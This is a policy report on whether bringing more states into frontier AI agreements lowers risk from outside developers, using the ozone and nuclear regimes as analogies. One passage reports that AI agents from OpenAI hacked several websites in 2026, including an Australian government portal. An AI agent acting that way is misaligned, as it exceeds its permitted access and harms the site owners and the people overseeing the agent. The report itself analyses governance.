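# Whether bringing more states into frontier AI agreements reduces the risk from developers outside them

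## What outside risk is and how joining could change it

In international agreements on frontier AI, governments accept common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, those able to pose serious risks to public safety. Developers in a few countries build these models, but people in almost every country can use them, and the harm can reach people who never have. A government can license, inspect or fine a laboratory on its own soil but not one abroad, and an agreement extends governments' reach only to laboratories in member states. This is why some proposals would bring in more states. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how joining affects a state's developers. Membership may subject them to inspection and safety rules, but it may also give them the chips, money and know-how to build more dangerous systems.

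In this report, a regime is a set of rules shared among states, along with any monitoring and penalties that support them. A state that has accepted the rules is a party, and any other state is a non-party state. An outside developer is a company, laboratory or agency that builds AI in a non-party state. Outside risk is the expected harm, to anyone, from AI built by outside developers. This includes harm to the non-party state's own citizens, so a regime that only shields its members, for example by blocking a foreign service, leaves part of the outside risk in place.

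*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as broadly trained, general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Unlike some other definitions, this one does not require a model to be among the best of its day. A model two years behind the leaders may still be dangerous, so an outside developer could cause harm without catching up.

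### Why no treaty covers everyone

As of December 2026, no binding worldwide regime for frontier AI exists. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the commitments that states negotiate on AI as soft law, meaning they have no legal force. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but for one region.

The nearest thing to an exception is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls it the world's first internationally binding legal text on the subject. Two years later it had not entered into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the European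 Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed, which expresses support for the treaty's aims but, unlike ratification, does not make a state a party. Signatories still have a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

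Even in force, the convention might do little about frontier models, because private companies do most frontier development and the convention exempts most private-sector activity. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects these exemptions to limit its effect.

No legislature can make law for all states, so a treaty is more like a contract than a statute and depends on the consent of the states that join it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. If 150 states agreed to limit the training of new models, a state that stayed out would have no obligations under that treaty, and neither would its companies. The 150 could change that state's incentives by refusing to trade with it, withholding chips from it or offering it money, but these measures would not change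 its legal duties.

The need for consent also shapes what states can agree on. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of legally binding rules, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because the forum requires every member to agree, the outcome was two more years of drafting proposals that may turn out to be optional. Weapons are a related but harder field, though the United States has taken a similar line on AI in general. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). States can also reject voluntary texts, as the United States and the United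 Kingdom did when they refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in 2025.

The AI agreements that do exist are partial. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but VOA found that it was not yet operational two months later. The two countries' presidents also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting includes this,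 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these arrangements has run long enough, or is binding enough, to show how joining affects a state's developers. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from older regimes on ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear material, money laundering and aviation, supplemented by the AI arrangements.

### How many states take part

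The most widely repeated figure on participation is that seven countries belong to all the main AI governance initiatives and 118 to none. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN Secretary-General appointed, published in September 2024. The group took seven initiatives from outside the United Nations:

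- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), both from the summit series on AI safety

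It then counted the states that had endorsed each one, without treating an endorsement by the European Union or the African Union as an endorsement by each member state. It found that 118 states had endorsed none, 68 had endorsed one to six, and the rest had endorsed more. The 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, one in the Eastern European group and none in the Western group.

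Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have been party to all seven initiatives, because one initiative is a G7 statement, and all seven countries were. The 118 figure is more informative. In this count, a "party" is a state that endorsed a text or sat in a drafting group, and none of the seven initiatives imposes a legal duty. The count also leaves out the UN's own instruments, such as the 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024.

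It is also becoming outdated. The sample stops at the Seoul summit of May 2024, but the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (October 2025) repeated the seven as a description of "current" initiatives. Since the summit, the General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both meant to include far more states.

Outside risk depends more on which states are missing than on how many. According to draft slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the 118 missing states include nine of the top 60 "AI nations". Most of the 118 therefore have little AI industry of their own.

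### Four routes from an outside developer to harm

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI), but running the finished model takes far less. As Trager and colleagues pointed out in 2023, this means that firms and states around the world can use even the most advanced systems once they get the trained model. They may get it because the developer publishes the trained parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter, or because someone copies it without permission. Developers cannot recall the copies of a model they have published. In 2023 theft was still a worry about the future, but by November 2026 the ten signatories of the supply-chain declaration were promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Theft also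 blurs the distinction between developers inside and outside an agreement, because a thief can take a model from a well-regulated laboratory to a state with no rules.

A cross-border attack requires a malicious user as well as a capable model. Someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one country and release it in another, or send AI-written propaganda and fraudulent messages to people anywhere. Ordinary cyberattacks already cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency showing 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 affected several member states. These figures cover cyberattacks of every kind, so they show how easily such harm crosses borders, but not how much AI adds to it.

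Harm can also occur without an attacker. An accident may spread through networks, or a developer may lose control of a system, meaning that it can no longer stop or correct what the system does. These risks became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Other laboratories then reported similar events. Australia had no regulatory authority over OpenAI. No catastrophe followed, but Australia would still have lacked that authority if one had.

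Outside developers can also add to risk through competitive pressure, even if they build nothing dangerous themselves. Because they are free of the rules, developers inside a regime, and the governments that host them, may cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the most direct path to losing control of very advanced AI runs through a race to the bottom among the leading nations. Trump's objection to international governance reflects this pressure, as he has warned that it could hold the United States back in its race with China. Harm from this route is not strictly outside risk, since the model that causes it comes from a developer inside the regime, but it still belongs in any estimate of how a state's staying out affects everyone else.

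### Ways of drawing states in

Governments can encourage a non-party state to join in three broad ways. They can offer incentives, such as payments or entry to their markets. They can offer standards, which are common requirements that a state meets through its own laws and that other states then recognise. Or they can offer technical access: chips, models, training and help with safety testing. In practice the three overlap. Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions against a minimum standard. Its member states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions and might also withhold chips from them. No such organisation exists as of December 2026, but the idea behind it has spread. That idea is conditional access, in which a state gets goods, markets or technology only if it accepts stated rules.

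The alternative is containment, in which parties leave a state outside the agreement and try to keep it from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Parties can use chips for either policy, by supplying them as a reward for joining or denying them to states that refuse.

### A test for whether joining lowers risk

A short calculation separates the ways in which joining can help from the ways in which it can backfire. Let c be the chance that a state's developers reach a dangerous capability if the state stays outside, and h_out the chance that this capability then causes serious harm. The risk from that state is c × h_out. Now suppose the state joins. New access to chips or expertise may raise the first chance from c to c'. The second falls to h_in, but only if the state complies, which it does with probability q. If it does not comply, h stays at h_out. Joining lowers the risk when

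c' × [q × h_in + (1 − q) × h_out] < c × h_out

The numbers in this example are invented and chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Outside the regime, c = 0.10 and h_out = 0.20, so the risk of serious harm is 0.020, or one in fifty. Joining raises c to c' = 0.15, and compliance cuts h to h_in = 0.05.

| Chance of compliance (q) | Risk after joining | Compared with 0.020 outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0075 | lower |
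| 0.8 | 0.012 | lower |
| 0.4 | 0.021 | slightly higher |
| 0 | 0.030 | higher by half |

The break-even point is about q = 0.44. In general, joining reduces the risk only if q exceeds h_out × (1 − c/c') ÷ (h_out − h_in). If joining brings no new capability, c' equals c and the threshold is zero, so any compliance reduces the risk. The threshold rises as access grows, and past a certain point even full compliance is not enough. In the example, the rules cut the chance of harm to a quarter, so an offer that more than quadrupled c would raise the risk even if the state complied fully.

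The three ways of drawing states in therefore carry different dangers. A standard that a state writes into its own law barely changes c'. Money may change it somewhat, depending on what the state buys. Chips and technical training change it most, and they need the strongest assurance of compliance in return. The comparison also changes if the parties could have contained the state. If containment had halved c to 0.05, the risk outside would have been 0.010, and joining on the same terms would have lowered the risk further only with q above about 0.89.

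Under the definition above, the outside risk from a state's developers drops to zero when the state joins, because they no longer count as outside developers. In the bottom row of the table, this happens even though the true danger rises by half. Joining reduces the real risk only if it makes those developers less likely to cause serious harm than they would have been had their state stayed out. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence of reduced risk, particularly if most of the states that join would have behaved well anyway (a selection effect), because their h_out was already low.

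Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the test simplifies a good deal. It treats compliance as all or nothing, when a state might enforce rules on releasing models but neglect security against theft. It also covers one state at a time, so it leaves out competitive pressure. When a rival accepts the rules, developers elsewhere have less reason to cut corners. But a state that was behind may gain chips by joining and become a rival for the first time. The test is still useful for deciding what to look for in the older regimes, namely how far membership spread the dangerous technology and how often members kept to the rules.

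### States without frontier developers

Most of the 118 states in the UN count have no company near the frontier, and for them c looks close to zero. Leaving them until last would still be risky, because a developer that finds the rules at home too strict can move or set up a subsidiary elsewhere. Chips can move too, and a company can rent data-centre capacity in a country where it has no office. Trager and colleagues observed in 2023 that access to computing resources was already dispersed, even though the chip supply chain was highly concentrated. A state with cheap energy and no AI law could therefore host a dangerous project even if it had no AI researchers of its own.

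Under the test, whether joining lowers the risk from such a state depends on what would have happened had it stayed out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c is 0.01 and that an offer of chips would raise it to 0.05, with h_out and h_in as before. The risk then rises from 0.002 to at least 0.0025, however faithfully the state complies. Now suppose that a developer fleeing regulation would have brought c to 0.05 anyway. The risk outside is then 0.010, joining adds no capability, and any compliance lowers the risk. The second case becomes more likely as a regime grows, because each new party leaves fewer places for developers who want to avoid the rules, which makes the remaining places more attractive to them. For a state in that position, an offer built on standards has an advantage over one built on chips because it puts a law in place before any developer arrives and does not supply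 the hardware that would attract one.

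## How the Montreal Protocol drew in states through trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so factories in a state outside the treaty could have undone what the parties achieved. Every state has now joined, and the treaty has 198 parties, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

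The Montreal Protocol had 60 parties when they met in London in June 1990. They accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). About 100 UN members had not joined. These countries emitted little at the time, but China and India, which were among them, had over a third of the world's population and were industrialising. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the limits then on offer.

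### The bans on trade with outsiders

The original treaty already penalised states that stayed out. The current wording, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties at the start of 1990 and exporting CFCs to them at the start of 1993. The 1987 wording, in an older version of UNEP's *Article 4*, applied the export ban only to parties that were developing countries. Parties also had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-parties. They had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and could not subsidise such exports, although equipment for recovering or replacing CFCs was exempt.

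The ban depends more on whether a state follows the treaty's limits than on whether it has signed the treaty. Parties may trade with a non-party state if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and the state has supplied data to support this. A party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. When the parties added new chemicals to the treaty, members that declined the new limits could lose trade too.

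Goods made with CFCs but not containing them were harder to control. Factories used CFCs to degrease components, and a component cleaned this way looks like any other. Article 4 only required the parties to decide by 1994 whether restricting such goods was feasible. An import ban on products made with AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

### What China and India asked for

The protocol gave developing countries easier terms from the start. Under the 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could meet the limits ten years late, as long as it stayed below that level. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could therefore have increased its consumption to about 330,000 tonnes a year without breaking the rules. That was more than a quarter of total consumption in 1986, which Down To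 Earth's *The road ahead* puts at about 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

The 1987 text also promised developing countries help with money and safer technology, but only in general terms, and China and India stayed out. As Pfluger recounts, both wanted rich countries to pay the full extra cost of giving up CFCs. China proposed a global fund and asked for free substitutes. Indian officials argued that rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's population, had consumed 88 per cent of the CFCs and should solve the problem themselves. They also feared that India would give up chemicals it could make and depend on foreign firms for replacements, so they wanted a binding duty to transfer the technology. India sought $1 billion for the fund, according to a commentary in The Hindu.

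The parties offered about a quarter of that at the London meeting. They set up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The British government similarly offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. Donors and recipients each held seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needed a majority within each group. Pfluger argues that this arrangement made the money easier to accept for governments wary of foreign control. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) also counts equity among the principles behind the treaty's success, along with flexibility and accountability.

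The parties also strengthened developing countries' position in the treaty itself. Its current text, in UNEP's *Article 5*, makes these countries' ability to comply depend on the finance and technology they receive. If a developing country cannot meet a limit because this help has fallen short, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case.

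The Indian and Chinese representatives both said at the end of the London meeting that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to their UNEP country profiles. By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $1.58 billion for China and $345 million for India. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts its total grants at $4.5 billion, for 144 developing countries, so China's share is roughly a third.

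India had less success obtaining technology, because governments could promise to transfer it but private companies held the patents. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, written after India joined the protocol, describes foreign companies that would share their know-how only in return for majority stakes in Indian firms.

Developing countries' cooperation still depends on the Fund, which is now shrinking. The parties have extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over. They had provided $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol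 Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Because Article 5 ties compliance to finance, poorer members may have grounds to excuse missed targets.

### Why joining pays once enough states are in

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known explanation of how the trade bans worked. A state benefits when others protect the ozone layer, even if it does nothing itself, so each state is tempted to leave the expense to the rest. A ban on trade with outsiders changes this choice because each state that joins makes staying out more costly. *Earth stewardship*, summarising Barrett's work, describes the result as a coordination problem, in which each state prefers to take part if most others do. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions.

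A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this works. There are N = 10 identical states, of which k have already joined. Joining costs a state c = 4 and brings it a direct benefit of b = 1. Trade with each partner is worth t = 0.5, and members and outsiders do not trade with each other. A state that joins gains k trading partners and loses the N − 1 − k states still outside, a net change of 2k − N + 1. It therefore joins if

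b − c + t(2k − N + 1) > 0

| States already in (k) | Change in trade | Gain from joining | Gain with a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A state gains by joining only once eight states are in. A payment of 2 to each joiner lowers the threshold to six. Without the trade ban, a joiner paid 2 would still lose 1 however many states had joined, so payments alone would have to exceed 3 per state. The two measures therefore work better together. This fits Pfluger's finding that China and India both weighed the offer of money and technology alongside the threat of sanctions.

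The donors can also end up better off. Suppose each new member's restraint is worth 1 to every state. If six states pay a total of 2 to bring in a seventh, they receive benefits worth 6 in total.

Once all ten states are in, one that left would lose 1.5, so none has a reason to leave. But if none are in, the first to join would lose 7.5, so staying out is stable too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) therefore conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit creates a coordination game at best. The model does not explain how the first eight states came to join. In the ozone case, many early parties had their own reasons to join. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* reports calculations in which the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and for some influential states justified even acting alone.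 For these influential states b was greater than c, so they needed no threat.

States also differed in how much trade they stood to lose. Article 4 covered trade only in CFCs and products containing them, so the ban mattered most to countries that exported such products. China's refrigeration industry earned substantial export revenues. Most of India's CFC users were small businesses that exported little, which may be one reason India was slower to join.

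A rival trading bloc weakens the incentive to join because outsiders can still trade with one another. Suppose four of the ten states form a bloc and never join. The agreement then has at most five members when the last undecided state chooses, and that state loses 0.5 by joining even with the payment. One large outsider can have the same effect. If eight states have joined and the only other outsider is an ordinary trading partner, the undecided state gains 0.5 by joining. But if trade with that outsider is worth more than 1, which is twice the usual value, the undecided state does better by staying out unless someone pays it to join. In AI, China could be such an outsider. The ozone regime never faced a comparable bloc, since China and India both wanted access to the members' markets and money.

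The threat must also be believable, because cutting off trade hurts a member's own importers and exporters. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. Members of the ozone treaty had their own reason to carry out the bans. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the bans kept firms from moving production to a non-party state and selling back into the members' markets.

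### How much the cheap substitutes did

The main rival explanation is that CFCs were unusually easy to give up. Chemical companies at first complained that alternatives were unrealistic and too expensive, but they developed substitutes fairly quickly. Pfluger argues that the change then mostly concerned industry, since consumers did not mind which coolant their refrigerators used. There were also few producers. In 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four, so governments knew where to send the money and which plants had to close.

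Some of the change also came before the treaty. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for fast climate action, traces the phase-out to consumer boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s.

Rich countries probably made their cuts mainly because of substitutes and self-interest, and the timing of the decline supports this. According to Down To Earth, production fell by over 71 per cent in the ten years to 1995, and consumption fell by about 75 per cent. Developing countries' limits were a decade behind, so rich countries must have made most of these cuts. Rich countries received no money from the Fund, and many had joined the Protocol before the Fund existed.

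For developing countries, the payments and bans look more important. Officials in China and India put economic growth ahead of the ozone layer, and both countries had been investing in CFC production during the 1980s. China's environment ministry claims that the country has eliminated 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since 1991, more than half of the developing world's total, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). Worldwide, the phase-out has reached 99.5 per cent. Cheap substitutes lowered c, but someone still had to pay to rebuild factories, and firms that sold only within China had no foreign customers pushing them to change. Cheap substitutes therefore seem to have been a condition for the treaty's success, but not a full alternative to Barrett's account. If they had been expensive, the Fund would have needed far more money, and the threshold for joining would have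 been higher.

### Illegal CFC-11 after 2012

In July 2007 China, then the world's largest CFC producer, closed five of its six remaining plants for CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. The closures came two and a half years before the 2010 deadline, according to Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert a global health catastrophe* (2007). A few years later someone again began making CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam.

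CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so scientists can calculate how fast its concentration should fall if nobody makes any more. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline measured at monitoring stations had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a source in the north, and measurements from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia. New production was the likelier cause, because leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain a rise of this size.

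In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with data from two stations closer to it, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jumped when the wind brought polluted air from the mainland. The team used these readings and computer models of air movement to estimate where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no station near enough.

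Publication put pressure on China. Other parties raised the matter at treaty meetings, and campaigners reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities inspected factories and acted against illegal producers. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year below the 2014–2017 average.

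It is uncertain how much of this decline was due to outside pressure. Park and colleagues found that emissions of other chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had fallen one to two years earlier than those of CFC-11 itself. This suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018, possibly starting before Montzka's team published in May 2018. Still, the measurements turned a suspicion into a specific complaint, and later readings let other governments check the fall in emissions without relying on China's word.

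China had been a party for two decades when the illegal production began, and by then the Fund had paid for much of its transition. Membership did not prevent the violation, but it meant that other parties could call China to account for breaking an obligation, and that its government had a reputation and future funding to protect. If China had stayed outside the treaty, the same factories would have broken none of its rules. In the risk test set out earlier, measurement and pressure raise q, the chance that a member complies.

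Enforcement problems have continued on a smaller scale. UNEP's profile of China lists a 2019 case in which a company hid 1.5 tonnes of a controlled refrigerant in a shipment of sponge mats bound for Uzbekistan. Customs officers confiscated the gas, but the fine was only 700 yuan, about $100. KT Press reported in November 2026 that countries' declared emissions of HFC-23, another greenhouse gas under the treaty, do not match estimates from atmospheric measurements. In July 2026, the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee decided to pilot projects that would improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

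### What frontier AI shares with CFCs

Like CFC production, frontier AI depends on a small number of companies, including chip suppliers, so states could in principle identify these companies and put conditions on what they buy. States are also similarly tempted to leave restraint to others.

But the ozone treaty's parties could offer safe substitutes, and AI negotiators have no equivalent. The Fund paid for substitutes that did the same job as CFCs without harming the ozone layer, so the more a country received, the less damage its industry could do. Article 4 could restrict the harmful technology and exempt the substitutes. AI chips are harder to separate this way, because the same hardware can train a safe model or a dangerous one. Giving up a powerful model may also mean giving up much of its commercial and military value, which makes c far higher than it was for CFCs.

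The ten-year delay would also be harder to copy, because a dangerous AI model might cause serious harm within days. Ozone damage builds up gradually, and the layer slowly recovers once emissions stop, so the treaty could survive a decade of growth in developing countries and several years of illegal production in China.

The greatest difference is in detection. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, and the wind carries it past instruments in other countries. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Satellites can show a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither method is enough to tell whether the chips are training a prohibited model or serving ordinary customers. Other people can test a model once its developer releases it, but a model kept for internal use may stay unknown. A stolen copy is even harder to find because it can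 run on hardware that would never attract attention.

Scientists in South Korea and Japan did not need China's permission to measure the air that reached them. To check a training run, inspectors would probably need access to the data centre, its records or its chips, which requires the host government's consent. Membership could therefore matter more for AI than it did for ozone, if states accept inspection when they join.

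## How the nuclear regime traded technology for inspection

Governments that join the nuclear regime let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites and expect help with reactors, fuel and training in return. The help is risky because a state that learns to run reactors also learns some of what it needs to build a bomb. In the earlier risk test, the help raises c, the chance that a state acquires a dangerous capability, and inspection has to offset that increase.

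### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 a US government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, found that atomic weapons and peaceful nuclear power needed the same industry and technology (recounted in Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The United States first tried to keep the technology secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952.

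President Eisenhower proposed a different policy in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. This would leave the nuclear powers with less material for weapons.

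The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 but never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the “Absolute Weapon”*, lists its main tasks as technical cooperation and safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most technology passed directly between governments. Some of these deals required safeguards, while others relied on a promise of peaceful use.

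The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made the exchange general. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to sharing it as fully as possible. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

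### How inspectors look for missing material

Safeguards work much like an audit. A facility reports how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, how much came in and how much went out. Inspectors then check what is left:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg. If inspectors find 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

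Measurement errors limit this method at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could reach 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. Even so, Roberts, who studied whether safeguards could cope with more nuclear power, warns that the system cannot be relied on to react quickly enough to a diversion.

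An audit also covers only the material a state declares. Iraq was an NPT party with inspected facilities, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* (Stern and Pepper, 2013) describes two tasks for safeguards: detecting diversion at known sites and giving assurance that a state has no undeclared ones.

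### How suppliers tightened the terms

States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had an advantage over members. Article III lets parties export nuclear material and specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, as long as safeguards cover the material involved. A non-party could therefore buy an inspected reactor from abroad and build an uninspected one beside it, whereas a member had to accept inspection of both. The ozone treaty's trade bans, by contrast, left outsiders worse off.

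India had obtained nuclear technology on even looser terms. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised peaceful use but did not have to accept IAEA inspection. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from this reactor and described the test as peaceful. The explosion prompted the United States to lead the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which set stricter terms for new American cooperation agreements.

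The NSG's members, now 48 governments, agree on export rules by consensus and apply them through their own laws. In 1992 they adopted a rule that closed the gap in Article III. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to buy a reactor or fuel now had to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards, whether or not it belonged to the treaty. The rule made exceptions for older contracts, so Russia could still build two reactors in India under a 1988 agreement.

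The United States later asked some buyers for more. Its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates required the Emirates to give up making nuclear fuel, a process that can bring a state close to a bomb. According to Cleary's study of such promises, the US State Department distanced itself from the term "Gold Standard" for these agreements almost as soon as Taiwan had accepted the same condition.

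In practice, access depended more on politics than on good behaviour. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers of civilian nuclear technology between 1950 and 2000 tended to sign agreements with allies, enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies. It finds very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. Competition between suppliers can also weaken the conditions they set, and Miller cites research describing a race to the bottom in export standards. A buyer that can get a reactor for political reasons, or from a less demanding seller, has less reason to accept inspection.

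### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether peaceful nuclear help leads to weapons, using data on more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000. States that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is ["proliferation-proof"]. He supported the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, adds cases such as American aid to Iran before the 1979 revolution and Soviet aid to Libya, according to the Rising Powers Initiative.

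In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which covers medicine and farming as well as nuclear power. They found that states that received help with the fuel cycle (the steps for making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use) were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the regime because the IAEA both provides this help and carries out the inspections.

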